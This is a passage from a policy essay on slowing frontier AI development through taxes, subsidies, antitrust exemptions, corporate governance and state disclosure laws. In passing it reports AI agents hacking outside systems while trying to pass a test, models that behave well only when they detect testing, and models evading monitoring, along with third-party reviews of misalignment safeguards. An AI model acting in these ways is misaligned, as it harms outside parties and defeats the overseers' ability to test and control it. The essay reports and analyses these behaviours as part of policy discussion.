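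The right rate is even harder to find, because it depends on a training run's chance of causing a disaster, and nobody can say whether that chance is closer to 1 percent or one in 100,000 for any particular run. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, a 1 percent chance implies a corrective tax of $100 billion, which would almost certainly stop the run. A chance of one in 100,000 implies a tax of $100 million, which a frontier developer would hardly notice.

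### What to tax

| Base | What the tax discourages | What it misses | How companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs | Gains from running a finished model for longer | Better methods, or training abroad |
| Tokens sold to users | Use of AI | Training and internal research | Reporting too few tokens, or running a downloaded model privately |
| Data-centre electricity | All computing, dangerous or not | Differences in danger between one use and another | More efficient chips, or moving to another state or country |
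| Profits | Very little, if companies can deduct their costs | Developers that lose money | Moving profits to low-tax countries |

Like a cap, a tax on training compute would weaken as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that requirement falls threefold a year, as is usually estimated, legislators would have to triple the tax rate every year to keep up.

A tax on tokens would miss most of what frontier developers do. By Gan's figure, at least 73 percent of one developer's compute spending doesn't go to serving paying customers. The tax could even backfire, because it would make serving customers less profitable, and a developer short of chips might then move some of them to research. But the developer would also have less revenue to pay for that research, so the overall effect is unclear.

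Electricity is easy to meter, and a tax on it would cover training, research and customer use. But the tax would fall equally on a frontier training run and a film-streaming service. Officials could try to tax only AI, but Faivre and Cen warn that companies would then relabel their AI work as something else.

### A tax on one training run

Suppose the compute for a training run costs $1 billion and the government adds a 50 percent tax, raising the cost to $1.5 billion. A developer that can't spend more than $1 billion could then buy only two-thirds of the compute. Under the scaling law for compute, its model's loss would be about 2 percent higher. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods are equivalent to another threefold increase in compute, the two together would make up for the missing third in about two months. A tax at a constant rate would therefore delay each new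 level of capability by that long, without slowing the growth that follows.

Now suppose the developer expects $500 billion if it leads the industry, and that doubling the run would raise its chance of leading by one percentage point. The larger run is then worth an extra $5 billion to it. The extra compute costs $1 billion without the tax and $1.5 billion with it, so the developer doubles the run either way. Only a tax above 400 percent would stop it. A weaker company that expects $120 billion from leading would gain $1.2 billion from the same doubling, so a 50 percent tax would be enough to stop it. A moderate tax may therefore deter the companies with the least to gain while the leaders keep scaling.

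The leader ignores the tax in this example because chips are scarce. If it could buy as many as it liked, it would already have expanded until another $1 billion of compute brought only $1 billion of advantage, and any tax would then make it cut back. According to Gan, Anthropic has told investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. While demand exceeds capacity, chip makers and data-centre owners might absorb part of the tax by lowering their prices, and the amount of computing would change little.

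An ordinary tax on profits would do even less. Before tax, the larger run costs the leader $1 billion and brings in $5 billion, a gain of $4 billion. A 50 percent profits tax that lets the leader deduct all its costs would leave $2 billion, which is still a good reason to go ahead. To discourage the race, the tax would have to take a large part of the prize without letting companies deduct what they spent to win it. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing exceptional profits as one response to catastrophic risk, since nobody can trace that risk to a single act, but they acknowledge that such a tax wouldn't put a price on any particular danger.

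### Does cheaper compute make AI safer?

A compute tax also makes safety research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when this matters. In their model, developers compete for a prize, and each divides the compute it buys between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all. A developer's safety, s, is the odds that it doesn't cause the disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 percent chance:

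s = constant × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

X_s and X_p are the compute the firm uses for safety and for performance. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

If compute gets cheaper and the developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α, β and θ are all 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 improve to 10.7 to 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90 to 91 percent. If θ is 2 instead, the odds fall to 6.4 to 1 and the chance to 86 percent. For identical developers, cheaper compute improves safety when θ is less than α/β and reduces it when θ is greater. A compute tax has the opposite effect in each case.

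Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as well as models trained to be helpful, which suggests θ may be low. The Hugging Face incident suggests θ may be high, because the agents got into trouble by doing things earlier models couldn't do. A tax that exempted safety research would largely avoid the problem, if officials could tell safety research from capabilities work.

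A government might instead offer cheap compute to the developer it trusts most. In the model, a huge subsidy to one developer makes everyone safer, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can take more care. A small subsidy can make everyone less safe by pushing a rival to take less care. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of inputs but did not prove them in general. The result for huge subsidies also assumes that the favoured developer has no reason to hurry except competition from its rivals, which is doubtful for a company with large bills to pay.

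### Slowing AI or sharing its gains

Most of the AI taxes that politicians propose are meant to share the gains from AI or help people who lose their jobs. Those aims conflict with slowing AI. A tax that stopped frontier training would raise nothing from it, and a government that depended on AI revenue would want the industry to grow. In August 2026, Gordon and Patel complained in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that people were debating which tax to choose before asking what lawmakers were trying to do.

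Economists who mainly want revenue tend to dislike compute taxes. In *Future tax policy*, based on a paper with Lee Lockwood, Korinek would treat AI services that people consume differently from investment in production. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use compute, so taxing it makes all of them more expensive. That is a good reason not to tax compute for revenue, but it doesn't settle whether to tax it to correct for any harm that training does to outsiders. If training a frontier model is itself dangerous, taxing the training is more direct than taxing what people later buy.

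Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) give the most detailed proposal for a token tax in *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference. They want researchers to work out how governments could add a surcharge to the price of the tokens a model processes for its users. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that bills a user $1 for tokens would pay the government 10 cents.

The company would have a reason to report too few tokens, so the cloud provider that runs the model would check. If the provider couldn't confirm the count, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of similar models. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so for now the tax would depend on the third. A token also isn't a fixed unit, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages and models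 than in others. A company running a downloaded model on its own chips would escape all these checks. Irwin and colleagues suggest catching such companies with an international register of advanced chips, which a pause would also need.

Irwin and colleagues take two objections particularly seriously:

- **Innovation.** Higher taxes reduce the number of patents and the amount of innovation. The paper would exempt small companies, phase the tax in only once AI profits become transformative, and leave out tokens that businesses buy to make their own products.
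- **Relocation.** Inventive companies tend to move to countries with lower taxes. A token tax depends on where the user is, so a company can't reduce it by moving its servers.

The answer on relocation is convincing, although the US might retaliate against countries that tax its companies, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. The answer on innovation implies that the tax would do almost nothing to slow AI, because developers would pay nothing on training or on much of their business trade, and nothing at all until AI was transforming the economy. Irwin and colleagues rate a token tax as a low risk to innovation and a compute tax as a high one, which someone who wants slower scaling would read as an argument for taxing compute.

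### What governments have done

Virginia has gone furthest, charging data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity since 1 July 2026 under a law that expires in mid-2028. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) calls it the first tax of its kind. A data centre drawing a gigawatt all year would pay about $96 million, which is about a fiftieth of what Anthropic spent on short-term compute in a single quarter.

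The tax's design also weakens the incentive to use less electricity. Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) caps the state's yearly revenue from the tax at $600 million and refunds the rest to data centres in proportion to what they paid. Once the industry uses about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, further growth doesn't raise its total tax bill. Virginia still gives data centres more than this tax takes, because it exempts their equipment from sales tax. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* reports that the exemption saved the industry $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, about three times the new tax's cap. The industry used to protect its tax breaks by threatening to leave, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, but the threat became less effective when other states began considering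 restrictions. Ohio and Utah have also moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them.

In Congress, none of the main tax proposals is chiefly about slowing frontier training:

- Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens to pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
- Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax the AI and digital advertising of the largest technology companies, and spend the money on worker programmes and unemployment benefits, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*.
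- Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on data centres to help the communities and workers they affect, along with limits on tax benefits for new ones.
- Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take a one-time tax of 50 percent of the biggest AI companies' stock for a public fund, as reported in PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026).

Kelly's bill shows how easily legislators can pick a bad tax base. Leahey (2026) points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes. Kilobytes measure the size of a file, not how much work a computer does on it. Other countries' plans are less definite, and an expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that tax officials can identify a single token.

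Governments could also stop subsidising scaling before they tax it. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. One of these breaks lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that this treats equipment and wages equally, because companies deduct wages immediately too. Ending this break would hardly slow scaling. At a tax rate of 21 percent and an interest rate of 5 percent, deducting $1 billion of chips immediately instead of evenly over five years is worth about $19 million, or 2 percent of the price.

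Faivre and Cen make a better case for AI taxes as a way to pay for oversight. Tax offices already exist, companies know how to file returns, and the Senate can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes. The federal centre that tests AI models received at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, so a tax as small as Virginia's could pay for it 60 times over. They also warn that companies may lobby for loopholes, or treat the tax as a fee that entitles them to carry on. A fee is enough to fund inspectors if the law reserves the money for them.

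### Do customers already pay for safety?

Part of the demand for safety comes from the market. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models an AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The agencies pay for the accidents, so a safer model is worth more to them and the provider can charge more for it. The agencies can also pay for further safety training themselves. Competition makes them spend more on this training than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others.

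The provider may still spend too little on safety. Suppose $6 million of safety training would save each of five agencies $2 million. If the provider can bargain for only half of the $10 million total, it would collect $5 million and so wouldn't do the training. A subsidy of a little over $1 million would make the training worth its cost to the provider. So would fines for accidents, if they raised the value of the training to each agency above $2.4 million.

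Fines and subsidies both increase safety in Tsoy's model. Fines need no public money, but they reduce profits and may put businesses off using AI. Subsidies raise profits as well as safety, at the public's expense. They work best when they go to whoever is doing the extra training, which means the agencies if they already train their models further, and the provider otherwise. A token tax would not increase investment in safety in this model and would often reduce it, because businesses sell less when each token costs more, and so have less to gain from preventing accidents.

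Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. Tsoy's model assumes that accidents increase in proportion to use and become steadily rarer with more safety training, which is reasonable for rude or mistaken chatbots. But an AI takeover might come without smaller losses first to warn customers. Most of its victims would also be third parties, so a travel agency would have little reason to pay extra for an AI system less likely to cause one. Even strong market demand for polite, accurate AI can do almost nothing to prevent loss of control.

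### Who should give up compute for safety research?

Governments could pay developers to do more safety research or require them to, but developers would have to take the chips from other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether the chips should come from serving customers or from capability research. His model has a single developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. The regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise get from AI during the takeoff period.

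If customers give up compute at a constant rate, safety research can rise from 5 to about 15 percent of total compute. Because of diminishing returns, this speeds up learning by only about 36 percent. Doing more of the research early is better, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if AI is less dangerous.

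Taking the compute from capability research instead removes about 25 percent more hazard for the same amount of safety compute, because slower progress also gives safety researchers more time. But it delays the point when capability research ends and frees its chips for customers. If customers could then use more than 63.5 percent of all compute, the delay hurts them so much that they do better to supply the safety compute themselves. If they could use less than that, capability research should contribute too. It should also contribute if it starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, because a cut then causes little delay. The developer whose accounts Gan uses may well start with more than that share.

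In the main case, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one percentage point more than customer funding does. The benefit of safety research is partly an assumption, because he sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the model included rivals, part of the gain would disappear, because developers would respond to better safety by racing faster.

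A subsidy on this scale would be expensive. If a developer spends $40 billion a year on compute, raising the share that goes to safety research by ten percentage points would cost $4 billion a year. A 10 percent tax on all its compute would raise the same amount, so the government could tax compute and return the money to developers that prove they spent it on safety. But developers would be tempted to claim the money for work they would have done anyway, or for capability research relabeled as safety research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised a similar question, whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

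Promises alone have a poor record. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to work on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026, according to Gan.

### Prizes, purchase commitments and small models

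A prize pays for a result, so the government doesn't have to judge how a developer spent its money. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if somebody makes one that meets a set standard. In 2009, for example, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries.

AI safety is harder to check than whether a vaccine prevents disease, because a model may behave well only when it can tell it is being tested. Faivre and Cen see the same weakness in tax reductions for models that score well on safety tests, since a developer might pass the tests without making its model much less dangerous. Prizes would probably work better for containment. For instance, a government could pay for a system that isolates AI agents if expert attackers fail to get anything out of it for a year. It could also promise to buy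 AI services only from developers that use such a system, so those developers would have a customer for a kind of safety that travel agencies don't demand.

Prizes would influence outsiders more than the leading developers. A $100 million award would be a large sum for a university laboratory, but only 2 percent of the $5 billion that the larger training run was worth in the earlier example. To compete for a prize, outsiders would need access to frontier models and enough compute to study them, which a government might have to provide.

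Support for small, efficient models could make scaling less attractive by giving customers a cheaper alternative. A tax could also exempt models below a certain size, though Faivre and Cen expect developers to restructure their systems to fit under any such threshold. The larger problem is that methods that improve small models often improve large ones too. Developers used Chinchilla's findings, for example, to train better large models. A government that wants to slow the frontier should therefore subsidize specific uses of small models, such as a diagnostic model in hospitals, rather than research into training all models more efficiently.

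## Could competition rules, ownership and disclosure slow the race?

Taxes and subsidies change the cost of scaling, but they don't stop developers from racing each other, and in Gan's main case the race causes most of the extra danger. The simplest way to end the race is for all developers to agree to slow down, but such an agreement could be illegal in the United States.

### Why agreeing to slow down is risky

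Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. A few kinds, classically agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that a court won't consider any justification. If every bakery in a town agreed to bake half as much bread, the price would rise, and a court would not consider the bakers' reasons. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause has the same form, because developers would be agreeing not to make or sell better products.

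Safety may fail as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an agreement about catastrophic AI risks, since most of the potential victims have no dealings with the companies. But a company that wrongly counted on this leniency would owe triple damages. If a slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $20, the damages would be $600 million.

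Much depends on how the pause works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody finds a remedy. Felstead compares several ways to arrange a pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
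| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| Developers sign a joint agreement | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Congress orders all developers to stop | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

The firm commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause hold would also prove to a court that the companies had made an agreement.

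Four subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), accusing them in a complaint filed on 18 September 2026 of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and other executives' public replies as acceptance. The complaint contains no leaked emails. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei's remark that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI had no need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit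 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

The suit looks weak on the facts. The executives agreed that a slower pace would be good, but nobody announced a limit, and the companies have kept releasing better models. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case against a pause that actually slowed development.

### What an exemption would allow

Congress could change the law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would let developers exchange information about serious dangers, such as a model that evades monitoring or helps someone build a biological weapon. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. Before doing so, they would have to tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division what the risk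 was and what they planned to restrict. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of the agreement serving another purpose was insubstantial.

That would permit a real pause, but it might also permit a cartel. Suppose three developers each plan to spend $1 billion on a new model, mainly to take customers from one another. If they all agree to skip it, each saves $1 billion, keeps its customers and goes on charging the old price. A sincere safety pause would save them just as much, so nobody could tell the two apart by looking at profits. The terms would be a better guide, because a sincere agreement would probably follow a failed test, leave companies free to cut prices, and end when an outside auditor confirmed that the problem was gone.

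The Schiff–Banks bill requires none of this. Developers would have to notify the government but wouldn't need its approval, and the notice would stay secret. The bill explicitly bans price-fixing when developers exchange information but not when they agree to delay, although price-fixers would struggle to prove good faith. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger.

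Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. Federal officials have been hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has since called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

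Antitrust experts are more open to cooperation, though not to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of those asked preferred agency guidance to an exemption, and one noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but Just Security warns that an answer often takes months. The agencies have also withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration, and in February 2026 they asked the public what new ones should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants them to protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center would ask whether a collaboration restricts output or suppresses innovation. Shared safety research would usually pass that test, but a pause would fail it even if the companies were sincere.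 New guidelines are therefore more likely to help developers share warnings than slow down.

Some reformers want tighter competition rules. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that an oligopoly controls the technology behind AI applications, and that regulators should set rules for these companies in advance instead of suing them afterwards. Such rules could reduce the reward for coming first. But Gan's model implies that the race would speed up if the rules also brought more developers to the frontier.

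### The White House Accord

The best-known agreement among developers so far says nothing about speed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new name for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control and audit:

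1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

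The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to hold back products. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Gan does not expect the accord to slow the race.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu sums up its message as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. But the government's response went beyond self-policing. A day later, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

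The fourth layer could matter most. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should also reach directors who don't run the business, but nobody would punish a board that ignored them too.

### Who controls the developers?

Directors of an ordinary company are supposed to serve its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The law lets them give up profit for safety but hardly forces them to. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and judges defer to any informed decision that a sensible,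 disinterested director could have made.

Both companies have also given a separate body power over the board. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees would eventually choose a majority of its directors, although a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without their consent. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that started OpenAI's business, kept the right to appoint and remove the business's directors in a 2025 restructuring, and one of the foundation's committees can halt the release of a model.

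The foundation also kept about 26 percent of the shares. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake of that size would be worth $325 billion, so a decision to slow down could cost the foundation tens of billions of dollars. Legal control may not be enough either. When the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

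These structures would be more convincing if they had led to decisions that cost the companies money. Three recent decisions probably did cost money:

- Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. A judge blocked the label in March 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September.
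- OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed reinforcement learning after this year's hacking incidents, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.
- Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". With its revenue flat, though, this was a poor time to sell anyway.

None of these cases shows a trust or foundation overruling managers who wanted to go faster. The managers seem to have made the decisions themselves, and an ordinary company might also have slowed down after its agents hacked strangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with bold and costly stands but considers its safety culture inadequate.

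Anthropic's share sale in November changed the pressures on the company more than it changed who formally controls it. The sale raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the buyers got only about 5 percent of the company and can't outvote the other shareholders. But managers now have to report profits every quarter and watch the share price every day, and a fall in the price makes it harder to keep staff who are paid partly in shares. However, the money makes Anthropic less dependent on its next funding round.

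The sale also made the public benefit duty easier to enforce. Shareholders of a private Delaware company must hold 2 percent of its shares to sue over this duty, a stake that would be worth $30 billion at Anthropic's valuation. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. A small fund concerned about safety could now sue Anthropic for neglecting its public purpose, but one concerned only with profit could also sue it for neglecting shareholders.

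### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by the idea of a "race to the top". If customers and talented staff prefer a careful developer, its rivals have to copy its precautions to keep up. Rivals have copied Anthropic to some extent. In 2023 it published rules on which safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year.

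Copying the leader helps only if the leader is safe enough. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Models' limited capability will stop providing protection as they improve, and every developer is trying to improve its models.

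Customers can't easily reward real safety either. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Buyers see only the public version, so a developer gains few sales by fixing a weakness they don't know about. Cotra adds that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, so published test scores don't settle that question.

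In Anthropic's favour, it could have vetoed METR's review or cut parts of it, and did neither. Since October it has given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and has had no veto over their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It can still remove confidential information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much wider access, again judged the risk low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. If rivals accepted the same scrutiny, that would be a useful race to the top. So far, competition over safety has changed what companies publish more than how fast they develop AI.

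### What the disclosure laws add

State laws now require some of this openness. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main ones:

| Law | Takes effect | Notable duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
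| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The full duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. This compute threshold is a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. The state laws let developers train models of any size, as long as they explain how they manage the risk.

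State fines are tiny relative to the leading developers' revenue. California can charge up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can charge the same for a first violation. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. OpenAI takes in that much in about 13 minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue on developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

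The American laws therefore depend on what other people do with the information. Courts can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. Investors can ask about an incident, and employees who see a company break its promises can report it with legal protection. The 72-hour reporting deadline also gives managers a reason to find out quickly what their agents have done. But disclosure also gives hostile lawyers evidence, and after the antitrust suit, companies may say less about safety than they otherwise would.

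Narrow definitions of a critical incident could leave important warnings unreported. In California, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts only if it undermined the developer's controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody physically, so OpenAI might have argued that it didn't have to report the attack. Illinois's yearly audits would probably catch persistent weaknesses, but a developer may release several new models between audits.

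Congress may override these laws before anyone knows how well they work. A House draft from June would block state rules for three years. It has sponsors from both parties, but one safety group considered it too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Mowshowitz thinks might be no better than passing nothing because it would override so much state law.

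### AI as a commons

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose removing the profit motive altogether. They draw on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of a larger economy. They think AI should be a global commons, a shared resource that people govern together. They propose that the leading developers become non-profits under collective ownership, or that governments move the work to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. They also favour specialised tools over agents that act for themselves.

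Caps would limit the energy that data centres use or the compute that developers use. Without a cap, efficiency gains can increase total energy use. Suppose better chips halve the electricity needed for each answer, and people respond to the lower price by asking for three times as many answers. Total electricity use then rises by 50 percent. An energy cap would prevent that rise, but developers could still use better methods to build more capable models within it.

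Changing who owns AI might not end the race either. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and governments raced to build nuclear weapons without a profit motive. An international laboratory would end the race only if every country with a serious AI programme joined and gave up its own.

O'Neill and colleagues also argue that an economy devoted to endless growth would train AI to pursue growth at humanity's expense. The Hugging Face incident suggests a different problem, since OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. A non-profit that trained its models the same way could have had the same trouble.

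A much older objection is that planners can't process enough information to run an economy well. O'Neill and colleagues reply that artificial general intelligence might overcome this limit. If so, the economy they propose would depend on the kind of powerful AI that its rules are meant to restrain.

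## Which harms can a pause or incentive reform reach?

People who want AI to be a commons worry mostly about inequality and the environment, while people who want to ban superintelligence worry mostly about extinction. A policy designed to address one group's concerns may do little about the other's, so the choice between a pause and incentive reform depends partly on which harms matter most.

### Present harms or future ones?

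Three days after the 2023 pause letter came out, four researchers published an angry reply. Their 2021 paper had warned about large language models, calling them "stochastic parrots" because they string words together without understanding them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) complained that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also rejected the idea that the race is inevitable and people can choose only its speed. They saw it as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" that regulation can change, which puts them much closer to incentive reform than to a pause.

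Two months later, Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

Other critics object to scaling itself. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that bigger models are often a waste. On many tasks, performance levels off as models grow. A model of about 1 gigabyte does well at outlining organs in medical scans, and one of 0.7 gigabytes does well at finding objects in photographs, while a large language model can need more than 20 gigabytes. In one study of hospital records, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted as well as deep learning. Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale sometimes helps but think the field rewards it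 so heavily that researchers neglect cheaper methods. Their case is strong for medical scans but weaker for agents that write software, because most of the evidence predates those agents and small specialised models can't do the same job.

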